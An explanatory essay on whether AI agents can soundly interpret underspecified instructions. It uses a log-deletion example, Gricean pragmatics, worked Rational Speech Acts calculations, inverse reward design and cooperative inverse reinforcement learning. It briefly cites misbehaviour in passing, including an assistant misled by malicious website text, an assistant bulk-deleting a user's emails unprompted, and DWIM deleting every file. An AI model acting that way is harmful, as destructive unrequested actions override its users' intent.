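# Whether an AI system can soundly judge the instructions it is given

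## What it takes to judge an instruction

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer from instructions in ordinary language. Such instructions leave a lot out. Suppose a user tells an agent with access to a company's server to "delete the old logs", meaning files in which a program records what it has been doing. The server has an archive folder for logs from past months and a working folder where the program starts a new log every day. The user could mean only the archived logs (reading A) or all logs except today's (reading B). If the agent acts on A when she meant B, some unwanted files remain and she asks again. If it acts on B when she meant A, it deletes recent logs that somebody may need, perhaps permanently.

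The agent has to choose one of these readings or find out which is right, and the four words are part of its evidence. The problem is older than language models, but it matters more now that programs act on their readings without a person checking each step. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the consequences of ambiguity grow more serious as models become more capable and more widely used.

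### Words, meanings and interests

An *instruction* is a set of words addressed to a system and meant to direct what it does. A *principal* is a person or body on whose behalf the system acts and whose instructions count. A system often has several. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, names as principals Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. In the log case, the user is one principal, and the company that installed the agent may be another, with its own rule about audit records.

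An instruction's *intent* is what the principal wanted to achieve by giving it, including limits they didn't state. For example, a principal who asks for old logs to be deleted also wants the customer database left alone, but wouldn't think to say so.

Lawyers have long distinguished the *letter* of an instruction, what its words require, from its *spirit*, what the person who gave it meant by them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, tells the model to respect both. It is easy to see why the letter won't do alone: a user can forget a "not", or paste in an error message with no request attached, hoping for an explanation. But reading for the spirit can go too far as well. If a user describes trouble with a colleague, OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest ways of handling it and never to message the colleague on its own initiative. (OpenAI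 revised the document in August 2026; the summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions none to this rule.)

An instruction is *ambiguous* if its words have more than one meaning. It is *underspecified* if, even with the available context, it leaves open which of several actions the principal wants. An instruction can be one without the other. "Delete the old logs" is ambiguous in any context, because "old" can mean "archived" or "from before today". But if the user complained a minute earlier that the archive was filling up the disk, the agent can tell that the user probably means the archived logs, so the instruction is barely underspecified. "Delete the logs from March" has one plain meaning, but it leaves open whether the agent should keep a backup.

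Intent is only one of six targets for an agent that Gabriel (2020) distinguished in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. An agent could do what the principal instructs, what the principal intends, what the principal's behaviour reveals they prefer, what they would want if they were rational and informed, what is objectively good for them, or what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) remarks that the AI literature often confuses these targets. They are easy to confuse because most of them usually lead to the same action.

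In the log example, the user's words, what she means, what she would want if she knew more, and what is good for her can all differ. Suppose she wants everything before today deleted, which is B, but yesterday's file holds the only trace of a break-in that nobody has noticed. Her words fit A and B equally, but she means B. If she knew about the break-in, she would want to keep yesterday's file and delete the other old ones. If some of those files record a mistake of hers, she might want them deleted even if she knew all the facts, though she could be better off keeping them and admitting the mistake.

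Intent, as defined above, is what she meant, which here is B. It corresponds to what Gabriel calls "expressed intentions", and he calls the distance between wording and meaning an "instruction-intention gap". He thinks alignment should go beyond closing that gap, because people can form intentions that are misinformed, irrational or harmful. He favours agents that follow moral principles and, within them, give some weight to a person's directions. This argument concerns what an agent should finally do. The agent must still interpret its instructions, because it has to understand a harmful request before it can decline it.

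Companies do not always keep the targets separate either. Anthropic distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and asks for care for people's "deep interests and intentions", which combines two items on Gabriel's list. Much of the training aims at another item, preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that existing efforts to align AI, including language models, rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. A model could become very good at producing what people pick without becoming equally good at working out what they meant.

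The border between an unsaid limit and a better-informed wish is not sharp. A rough test is how the user would react to hearing what the agent did or found. She would say "of course" if the agent told her it had left the customer database alone, so that limit was part of her intent. If it told her that yesterday's file shows a break-in, she would say "I had no idea". Keeping that file was therefore not part of her intent, though she would certainly want the agent to tell her about it. Many cases will fall between these two reactions. Gabriel also points out that an agent may need to understand people's preferences and values well just to follow their intentions, since the implied meaning of a term can depend on them. For example, what counts as an "old" log depends partly on why people keep logs.

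A harder problem is that the user may not have decided what she wants. Gabriel, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that intentions are elements of plans, and that plans are typically partial and filled in later. The user may have wanted some disk space without ever asking herself whether she meant the archive or the daily files. In that case neither is her intent. An agent that searched the context for clues and became 90% sure she meant one of them would be wrong, and more clues wouldn't help, because she hasn't decided yet.

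### How the instruction reaches the model

An employee told to "delete the old logs" may hear it in person from a colleague they know, whereas a language model receives the instruction as text, or sometimes as images or sound. The model's *context* is all the information it has been given when it acts, including instructions, earlier messages, files and tool results.

In OpenAI's specification, the application builds a list of messages and gives each one a role that marks its source: "system" for OpenAI, "developer" for the application's builder, "user" for the user, "assistant" for the model's own earlier output, and "tool" for another program's output. The standing instructions that a developer or business places before the user's messages are usually called the *system prompt*, although OpenAI gives them the developer role. Software then converts the messages into a sequence of tokens,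 which for text are words or pieces of words, and the model produces more tokens in reply. If the reply calls a tool, for example with a command to list the contents of the log folder, the application runs the command, adds the result to the list as a new message, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn.

By the time the agent has to choose between A and B, the user's four words may be a tiny part of its input. The input also includes a system prompt, which might tell the agent to look after the company's servers and keep its answers short, a listing of files with names and dates, and possibly a note an engineer left in the folder that reads "safe to clear". The application sets the role labels, which the model cannot change, and OpenAI's rules attach authority to them. Developer messages outrank user messages, while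 tool results and quoted text have no authority by default. The engineer's note therefore has no authority over the agent, though it is still a clue to which files people need. But the labels only help if the model has learned what they mean and gives them the right weight. The model has to interpret the user's instruction, as it does the listing and the note, and the instruction is also part of the evidence for its own interpretation. This is circular, which may or may not cause harm.

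Much of the information needed to judge an instruction never reaches the model. OpenAI says an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still has. If she explained on Monday what she means by "old", the explanation may be gone by Thursday. An assistant running inside another company's application cannot tell whether a separate human user exists. Developers can also insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so its record of what it has promised could be wrong.

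### "Do What I Mean"

Programmers faced a small version of this problem in the 1960s, when Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", for an early version of the programming language Lisp. It later became part of the Interlisp system. According to Xerox PARC's *DWIM*, a chapter of the 1983 Interlisp manual, Interlisp called DWIM before reporting an error when a program hit an undefined function or a name with no value. DWIM then tried a repair based on the current computation and the user's recent actions and mistakes. If someone typed PRETTYPRNT, it searched a list of functions that the user often called, found PRETTYPRINT and ran that. If an 8 or a 9 appeared inside a name, it guessed that the user had missed the shift key while typing a parenthesis.

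The user could choose how much to let DWIM do. In CAUTIOUS mode, it showed the user most corrections to a program before making them and waited for approval, but it made most of these anyway if the user didn't answer within a set time. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections immediately and printed a message about each. According to the manual, DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects an error", and a wrong guess did no harm because the program had already failed and the user would have had to step in anyway. A footnote makes an exception for a correction that starts a destructive computation, and adds that this had not yet happened.

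Hacker folklore includes an example of a system misjudging an instruction. According to the *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, where the text editor marked backup files with a dollar sign at the end of their names. A programmer who wanted to free some disk space typed "delete \*$" to delete every file whose name ended that way. DWIM reported that there were no such files, interpreted the command as "delete \*", which means every file, and started deleting. He stopped it after about half a dozen files. The story gives neither a date nor the programmer's name, and it may have been embellished. In the story, the command was correct and DWIM should have done nothing, but it treated the empty result as proof of a typing error.

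In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled using a DWIM command on a later Lisp machine and called it a "microcosm" of the modern alignment problem. The comparison holds up, with one large difference. An error triggered DWIM, so something had visibly gone wrong and the only question was how to fix it. An agent told to "delete the old logs" can complete either A or B without an error or warning, so nothing outside the agent prompts it to consider what the user meant.

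### What makes a judgement sound

Whether an agent judges an instruction soundly depends on how it gets from the context to the action, not on whether the action turns out to be correct. An agent that picks A on good evidence may still be wrong, and one that deletes everything but today's file without thinking may happen to do what the user wanted. Sound judgement has four requirements.

An agent's reading of an instruction has to fit all the evidence. If the user has just complained about the archive, an agent that takes "old" in its most common dictionary sense and ignores the complaint has judged badly, even if its guess turns out to be right.

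The agent's confidence also has to match its accuracy, a property statisticians call calibration. When the agent is 80% sure of a reading, it should be right about 80% of the time.

An agent must also notice gaps in its instructions, and calibration does not guarantee that it will. Imagine a system that is 70% sure of its reading of every instruction and right 70% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but it cannot tell which instructions it should ask about. Breck Baldwin, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, addressed a small version of this problem in his work on pronouns, summarised in *CLiFF Notes*, edited by Stone and Levison (1995). Programs that work out whom "he" refers to typically ranked all the people mentioned so far by prominence and chose the highest one that fitted. Baldwin's counterexample was "Earl and Ted were working together when he fell into the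 threshing machine." A strict ranking always puts one man above the other, so the program picks one even though a human reader cannot tell who fell. Baldwin let candidates tie and required a unique winner. When Earl and Ted tied, the program could detect that it lacked information and do something else, such as wait for more text. In his early results, it was roughly 85 to 90% correct on pronouns with two or more plausible candidates. For an agent that can delete files, detecting ties is more useful than this accuracy, because the agent can then ask before acting on an ambiguous instruction.

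Finally, the agent has to act on its conclusion. It may correctly conclude in its written reasoning that an instruction refers to the archived logs, but that interpretation is of no use if its next command empties the working folder.

People often conflate three questions: whether a system can infer what someone meant, whether it can tell when it can't, and whether it acts on what it has inferred. The *Model Spec* does something like this when it lists "misaligned goals" as a single category of risk. The category covers an assistant that pursues the wrong objective because it is misaligned, one that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files, and one misled by malicious text on a website. This grouping is reasonable enough for a list of dangers but too coarse for finding out what went wrong.

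In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete old promotional emails from the last six months. In the response OpenAI approves of, the assistant offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails so that she can get them back. In the one it rejects, the assistant says "Sure!" and starts deleting in bulk. Her inbox would look the same afterwards whether the second assistant misread what she wanted, read her roughly right but missed that some of the emails were borderline, or noticed the doubt and went ahead anyway.

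Working out what a user meant, recognizing when the meaning is unclear, and acting on that reading require different tests. For the first, an experimenter can ask a model what the user meant, with no tools attached and nothing at stake. For the second, she can remove the one clue that settles the meaning and see whether the model becomes less confident or starts asking questions. For the third, she has to give the model the delete command and compare what it does with what it said, because a correct answer about the user's meaning is weak evidence of which command the model will run next.

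## How intent can be inferred from an instruction

A human administrator who hears "delete the old logs" from a colleague considers both what the words mean and what he could have said instead. If he had wanted to delete everything up to yesterday, he could easily have said "all but today's", so he probably meant something else. Linguists use the term *pragmatic inference* for working out what a speaker means from the words they chose and the words they could have chosen. It is the main account of how anyone gets from an instruction to the intent behind it. On this account, an instruction is evidence, and what it shows depends on how the speaker came to choose it.

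### Grice's maxims

Most later research builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's version of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also coined the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys without saying it.

Grice assumed that people who talk to each other are cooperating. Under his *cooperative principle*, speakers contribute what the conversation needs at that point, given its purpose. The course handout *Grice's System* lists his four groups of maxims, which make the principle more specific. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, they shouldn't say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant." Under Manner, speakers should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly.

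Listeners can infer what a speaker wants by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, unless they have reason to think otherwise. The online guide *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* opens with the question "Can you pass the salt?" Taken literally, it asks whether the listener is physically able to pass the salt. Both people already know the answer, so a cooperative speaker must want something else, most likely the salt. An agent that answers "Can you delete the old logs?" with only "Yes" has skipped this reasoning. According to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, two-year-olds can already understand indirect requests, while the earliest evidence for implicatures of quantity comes from four-year-olds.

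The log example concerns quantity. "Delete all but today's logs" is more informative than "delete the old logs", so a user who meant B (everything except today's file) would have had a reason to say it. She didn't, which is some evidence that she meant A (only the archived logs).

An implicature is only some evidence of intent, because a speaker can always cancel it, according to the overview of the topic on the philosophy index PhilPapers. A user could type "delete the old logs, and by that I mean everything before today" without contradicting herself. An agent that reads implicatures should therefore assign a probability to each possible intent, but Grice's maxims don't supply those probabilities.

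### The Rational Speech Acts model

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned the reasoning into a calculation, now known as the Rational Speech Acts model. It has three layers, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) set out one by one in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*. In the formulas below, *i* is a possible intent, *u* is what the speaker says, and ∝ means "proportional to". Each option's score is divided by the total of all the scores so that the probabilities add up to 1.

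At the bottom is a *literal listener*, who knows what words mean and nothing else:

L₀(i | u) ∝ P(i) × T(u, i)

P(i) is the probability of intent i before anyone speaks, and T(u, i) is 1 if the words u fit that intent and 0 if they don't. The literal listener rules out the intents that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

Above the literal listener is a *speaker*, who picks words by imagining how the literal listener would take them:

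S₁(u | i) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(i | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the effort of producing the phrase, such as typing it. The number α is the speaker's rationality. The larger it is, the more consistently the speaker picks the best phrase. If α is 1 and all phrases take equal effort, the speaker uses each phrase in proportion to the chance that it will lead the literal listener to the right intent.

The *pragmatic listener* then reasons backwards from the words to the speaker:

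L₁(i | u) ∝ P(i) × S₁(u | i)

An AI system can infer intent from an instruction using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. An intent becomes more probable if a speaker who had it would have been likely to choose the instruction's words.

Suppose the agent considers only A and B and thinks them equally likely before the user types anything. Suppose also that the user can choose only between "delete the old logs", which fits both A and B, and "delete all but today's logs", which fits only B. The two phrases take equal effort to type, and α is 1.

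Given the instruction "delete the old logs", the literal listener assigns each intent a probability of 1/2 because both fit. Given "delete all but today's logs", it would assign intent B a probability of 1.

A user who wants A types "delete the old logs" with probability 1, because no other phrase fits. A user who wants B could type either phrase. A literal listener would infer B with probability 1/2 from "delete the old logs" and with probability 1 from "delete all but today's logs". Dividing each probability by their total of 3/2 shows that a user who wants B types the first phrase with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

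After reading "delete the old logs", the pragmatic listener scores A at 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and B at 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Dividing each score by their total, 2/3, gives A a probability of 3/4 and B a probability of 1/4. A's probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4 only because the user could have typed another phrase and didn't.

Someone who wants A is three times as likely to type these words as someone who wants B, so the words triple the odds on A, whatever the starting odds. If this user has meant B on four out of five past occasions, the odds on A rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4. The probability of A is then about 43%, so the agent should lean towards B. (This calculation assumes that the literal listener's starting odds are even, as Scontras and colleagues usually do.) An agent can draw the correct implicature and still conclude, from everything it knows, that the implicature is false in this case.

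Frank and Goodman tested the model on a game with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants to point out one of them with a single word and says "blue". Someone who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so the blue square is the better guess. With even starting odds and α at 1, the model gives the blue square 60% and the blue circle 40%. Frank and Goodman's *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) list 745 online participants. Some played the speaker and some the listener. Frank and Goodman told others only that the speaker had used an unknown word, and used their guesses about which object it meant to estimate the starting odds. They report that the model's predictions were close to people's judgements.

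The speaker formula also captures three of Grice's four maxims. Scontras and colleagues show that it splits into a factor for truth (Quality), a factor for how few possibilities the words leave open (Quantity), and a factor for economy (Manner). The fourth maxim, Relation, has no factor of its own. In practice, whoever builds the model accounts for relevance earlier, when choosing which intents and phrases to include.

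Goodman and Frank write in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that extended versions of the model also cover vagueness, hyperbole, irony and metaphor. These versions add reasoning about the speaker, such as her goals and how she uses words. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment by Schuster and Degen in which listeners changed their expectations about how a particular speaker used "might" and "probably" after very little evidence. An agent that has worked with the same user for a month could similarly learn what she means by "old", if the earlier conversations are still in its context.

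Scontras and colleagues present the model as an account of the problem a listener has to solve, and leave open how brains solve it. The account applies to language models in the same way. An agent might contain nothing that resembles a literal listener and still arrive at 3/4. If it reliably gets such answers right across many cases, it is drawing the inference well.

### Stated goals as evidence

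An instruction can be a formula as well as a sentence. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, the designer states the goal as a *reward function*, a formula that scores the program's behaviour. Designers leave things out of these formulas much as people leave things out of sentences. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat its reward function, which the designer wrote with a particular environment in mind, as evidence of what she wants and not as the definition of it.

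In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that works well on both. The robot then encounters lava. Her reward function doesn't account for lava, so the robot may drive straight into it if it follows the function to the letter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment they are designing for. Let *w* be the true reward, as a list of weights for features such as grass and dirt, and let *w̃* be the reward that Alice wrote. Let *φ̃* be the average amount of each feature that the robot would encounter in the training environment if it followed *w̃*. Then:

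P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

The product w·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that Alice's formula produces in training, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Reversing this with Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief about what she really wants:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the reward functions Alice could have written. It plays the same role as the untyped phrase in the log example. The paper draws a direct parallel with Grice, comparing the designer to a speaker. The robot that follows the formula to the letter corresponds to the literal listener.

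A small calculation shows why this helps with lava. Suppose the true weight on lava could be −10, 0 or +10, and the robot at first considers them equally likely. The training environment has no lava, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero, each weight is multiplied by zero, and all three candidates score the same. After reading Alice's formula, the robot therefore still gives each a probability of 1/3. Because it knows she designed the formula for the training environment, the robot can work out that the formula is good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava.

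The possible rewards for lava, −10, 0 and +10, average to 0, so a robot that maximises average reward would act as if Alice had said lava was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw a sample of possible true rewards and plan for the worst of them. They trained it on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, tested it on maps with 5% lava, and counted how often it ran into the lava. When the robot had a clear signal for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava.

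They also tried a harder version, in which the robot saw only raw measurements and Alice had built no lava detector. The method still kept the robot out of lava when the reward depended directly on the raw measurements. It did less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, but it looked only for rewards that were weighted sums of the raw measurements, and the labels are not such sums. The researchers admit that planning for the worst also has a drawback: a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold.

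The idea carries over to written instructions quite naturally, and to system prompts above all.

A company might write "delete logs after 30 days" into its system prompt when the log folder holds only debugging output. A year later, another team starts keeping audit records there. The rule is good evidence of what the company wants done with debugging output but poor evidence about audit records, which its author never considered. An agent that can tell what situation the author had in mind should trust the rule less the more the current situation differs from it.

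### When the person knows that the agent is learning

Alice wrote her formula for a robot that she expected to follow it exactly. People act differently when they know someone is trying to learn from them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had already modelled this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ that the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot's ignorance lowers the reward for both, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the game doesn't reward teaching or learning separately.

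In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, and can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to act this way would conclude that she likes staples better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. One of each is the better choice once θ passes 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry it stays better up to 51/92.

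She now communicates through her choice of what to make. A user does the same with words when she avoids "old" because she knows how the agent will interpret it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a navigation experiment with 500 randomly drawn reward settings. A simulated human either took the most rewarding route or took one that showed the robot where the rewards were. The robot estimated the rewards better and did better on every measure after watching the instructive routes. In a follow-up, it did best when it expected the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational. A robot learns nothing from watching if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, it can't tell apart the many preferences that lead to the same best route.

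The best strategies in this game require the two players to agree on a policy before the human learns θ, which the researchers call infeasible in reality. A user and an agent have made no such agreement. A shared language partly makes up for this, since both know roughly what people mean by "old", but the log example shows that a rough understanding is not always enough.

### Words and actions together

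People's actions often clarify what they say. If someone carrying a box says "Can you hold that door?", she means the one she is walking towards. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that uses both a person's words and her actions to infer what she wants.

The assistant starts with a list of goals the person might have and treats them as equally likely. For each goal, a planning program works out how the person and the assistant could reach it together with little effort. The assistant assumes the person roughly follows this joint plan and sometimes mentions a few important steps. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to express those steps in the words she used. The assistant multiplies these probabilities to update its belief about her goal, then takes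 the action with the lowest expected effort.

Tan and colleagues warn that an assistant that has been standing still could treat its own inaction as evidence that the person's goal requires no help. Their assistant updates only on what the person does and says, not on its own choices.

They tested it on 30 problems in a puzzle game where a player wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors that open with keys of the same colour. In one problem, the player asks for a red key when there are three, and the assistant has to infer from her direction which one she needs. In another, she asks for one red key but her route requires two, so the assistant fetches both. A hundred people in the United States judged 15 problems each, which gave 50 judgements per problem.

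| Who or what made the judgement | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' assistant | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The assistant, using words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| The assistant, using actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Literal reading, nearest match | – | 0.65 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |

A perfect score on identifying the true goal was impossible, because some problems don't contain enough information to determine it. The assistant's beliefs about goals correlated at 0.93 with the average human judgement, and its choices of help correlated at 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement up to scale. The typical participant's correlations with the average were somewhat lower, at 0.85 and 0.87.

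In 25 further problems, set in a simulated household, the assistant gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 when it used both the person's words and actions, compared with 0.37 for words only and 0.25 for actions only. In one problem, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". The sensible reading is three of each, though the request doesn't give a number.

These results are good evidence that words and actions together reveal far more than either does alone, but weaker evidence that the method would work on a company's server. The researchers designed the problems, and the simulated person followed the kind of plan the assistant expected. The assistant also checked every possible goal one by one. This is easy with four gems but, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, becomes impractical with many goals, plans and commands.

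### How well language models draw these inferences

Developers don't usually build a language model around such formulas. The model learns from large amounts of text and then from further training on how to respond, so any skill at pragmatic inference has to come from that training. Early tests suggested that the text alone was not enough. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could resolve implicatures. For example, if someone asks "Did you delete the logs?" and the reply is "The disk is still full", a listener would normally take that as a no. Without any worked examples, models with only the initial training on text got around 60% right, which the paper describes as close to random, while humans got 86%.

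Fine-tuning on instructions written for individual examples helped models gain pragmatic understanding, but fine-tuning on conversations or on instructions written once for a whole benchmark did not produce it. This suggests that the skill depends on how developers train a model to respond and doesn't simply come with fluency.

The 60% result is too old to show a limit on the models of 2026. GPT-4V's poor results on the gem puzzles are also old, and they are hard to interpret because the model had to work out routes through locked doors from a picture of the final position. Tan and colleagues suspect that it failed at the spatial reasoning and planning, so it may have understood the requests perfectly well.

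Stock examples are also hard to use as tests of any model, however recent. "Can you pass the salt?" appears in so many discussions of the subject that a model could answer correctly from memory. A stricter test would give the user a fixed menu of commands, add or remove one, and check whether the model's confidence in A changes as it should. A model that has only memorised what people usually mean by "old logs" would give the same answer for every menu.

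### What the account assumes

The inference above assumes that the speaker chooses words with some care. In the log example, raising α from 1 to 4 models a more careful user, who would hardly ever type "delete the old logs" if she meant B, so the probability of A rises from 75% to about 94%. If she picks at random among the phrases that fit, the probability is only 67%. Scontras and colleagues see no principled way to fix α in advance, and researchers usually fit it to data. They also suggest that some phrases come to mind more easily than others, however rational the speaker is. If "delete the old logs" comes to mind twice as readily as the alternative, the probability of A drops from 75% to 67%.

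The agent also needs the right list of possible intents. Suppose the company normally keeps logs for 90 days, and the user might mean the logs older than that. Call this intent C, and assume that only "delete the old logs" fits it. Running the three formulas again gives A and C a probability of 4/9 each and B 1/9, so A falls from 75% to 44%, tied with C. An agent that never considered C would still report 75% for A, with no sign that anything was missing. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because an intent that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the same limit for inverse reward design, which can't be expected to work unless the robot's starting beliefs include something close to the true reward. If the user hasn't decided between A and B, no intent on the list is correct.

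The easiest assumption to overlook is which phrases the speaker could have used. The calculation included two, but she could also have typed "delete the archived logs", which fits only A. If the calculation also includes that phrase, and it takes the same effort as the others, a user who wants A types "delete the old logs" only a third of the time, the same as a user who wants B. The probability of A then falls back to 1/2. Whether the agent should be 75% sure or undecided thus depends on whether "delete the archived logs" would have occurred to her, and the agent cannot tell that from her four words. Scontras and colleagues call the choice of alternatives an open issue for theories of pragmatics in general.

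An agent with a wrong model of the speaker can do worse than one that reads literally. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, when a human and a robot share the same payoff, a robot that takes a human literally when she is trying to teach does better than a robot that expects teaching from a human who isn't. An agent that infers much more than a phrase literally says needs some reason to believe that the user meant it, and much of what it knows about how she chooses words comes from her other words, which it also had to interpret.

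## Whether the circularity prevents sound judgement

Interpreting an instruction can involve three kinds of circular reasoning, which do very different amounts of harm, although a sceptic could object that any circularity makes the result untrustworthy, however intelligent the agent is. First, an agent's reading of an instruction depends on its reading of the situation, which the instruction also changes. For example, an agent told to "delete the old logs" interprets the user's words using what it knows about her, and those words are part of what it knows. Second, a user chooses her words by thinking about how the agent will take them, while the agent interprets them by thinking about how she chose them. Third, any rule for interpreting instructions is also a text that the agent has to interpret.

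### Words and situation

Philosophers call the circle between words and situation the *hermeneutic circle*. In its classic form, a reader needs to understand the whole of a text to understand its parts, and vice versa. Something similar holds for a speaker's words and thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Donald Davidson's view that what people's words mean and what they think explain each other, and neither comes first. An interpreter who had to fully work out one before starting on the other could never begin.

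An agent can work on both at once. Suppose it doesn't know whether the user is a *careful* speaker, who chooses words as in the speech model above, or a *literal* speaker, who picks at random among the phrases that fit. As before, she can type "delete the old logs", which fits both A (only the archived logs) and B (everything except today's file), or "delete all but today's logs", which fits only B. The agent starts by treating the four combinations of meaning and speaker type as equally likely. It then multiplies each one's probability by the chance that a user of that type, with that meaning in mind, would type "delete the old logs".

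| Intent | Speaker | Starting probability | Chance of typing the phrase | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | careful | 1/4 | 1 | 6/24 |
| B | careful | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/24 |
| A | literal | 1/4 | 1 | 6/24 |
| B | literal | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/24 |

The products add up to 17/24. The two rows for A make up 12/17 of that, so the agent should be about 71% sure of A. The two rows for a careful speaker make up 8/17, so the probability that she is careful drops from 50% to about 47%, because literal speakers use the vaguer phrase a little more often. The agent uses its view of the speaker to interpret her words and revises that view in the same single update, so the reasoning is not circular. Its view of her also has only a modest effect on the result, since the probability of A would be 75% if she were certainly careful and 67% if she were certainly literal.

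The circularity does lead to error if an agent counts the same evidence twice. If the agent starts from its new probabilities and applies the same four words again, the probability of A rises to about 85%, and a third pass takes it above 92%, even though the user has typed nothing new. An agent that keeps returning to the instruction during a long chain of written reasoning could make this mistake without noticing.

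The agent can also go wrong by settling one question before considering the other. Suppose the user might be freeing up disk space or resetting the server for a new team. Weighing everything, the agent should give 50% to "freeing space, and means A", 30% to "resetting, and means B", and 10% to each of the mixed combinations. If it first decides that she is resetting the server, B becomes the more likely reading, and assuming B then makes resetting the more likely purpose. The agent has reached a *fixed point*, a reading that stays the same when fed back into the reasoning that produced it. Freeing space and A is also a fixed point, and a more probable one, but the agent will never reach it from there by alternating between the two questions. If it had considered all four combinations together, it would have given A 60%.

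A reading can be entirely consistent and still be wrong. Real agents face too many combinations to list, so they have to take shortcuts, and some of these will lead to this kind of mistake. That is a reason to check the reasoning, but it doesn't make sound judgement impossible.

### Speaker and reader

The speech model stopped after one round, in which the listener reasoned about a speaker who reasoned about a literal listener. The mathematics allows more rounds. The speaker could anticipate the listener's reasoning, the listener could anticipate that, and so on.

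In the log example, the literal listener gives A a probability of 1/2, and the first round of reasoning takes it to 3/4. In the next round, a user who wants B knows that the listener will give B only 1/4 if she types "delete the old logs", but will certainly get it right if she types the longer phrase. She therefore uses the first phrase with probability 1/4 divided by 5/4, or 1/5. A listener who expects this gives A a probability of 1 divided by 6/5, which is 5/6. The round after that gives 7/8. In general, after *n* rounds:

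P(A) = (2n + 1) / (2n + 2)

This gets arbitrarily close to 1. Certainty about A is a fixed point, because if the listener is sure that "delete the old logs" means A, a user who wants B will never type it, so the listener is right to be sure. The answers converge as the "I think that she thinks that I think" reasoning is repeated.

The value they settle on can be wrong. If the user is a literal speaker, the right probability for A is still 2/3, because a third of literal speakers who type these words want B, however long the agent reasons. One round of reasoning already gives 3/4, which is too high. Each further round makes the agent more confident and less accurate, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

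In this example the agent becomes overconfident about A, which is the safer reading because acting on it by mistake only leaves some files in place. But if the agent believes that the user's other option was "delete the archived logs", which fits only A, the same numbers apply to B. Further rounds then make the agent almost certain that it should delete everything except today's file, even though the user has still typed the same four words. If the agent thinks she could have typed any of the three phrases, the probability stays at 1/2 in every round. The agent never uses the rounds to test the list of phrases it started with.

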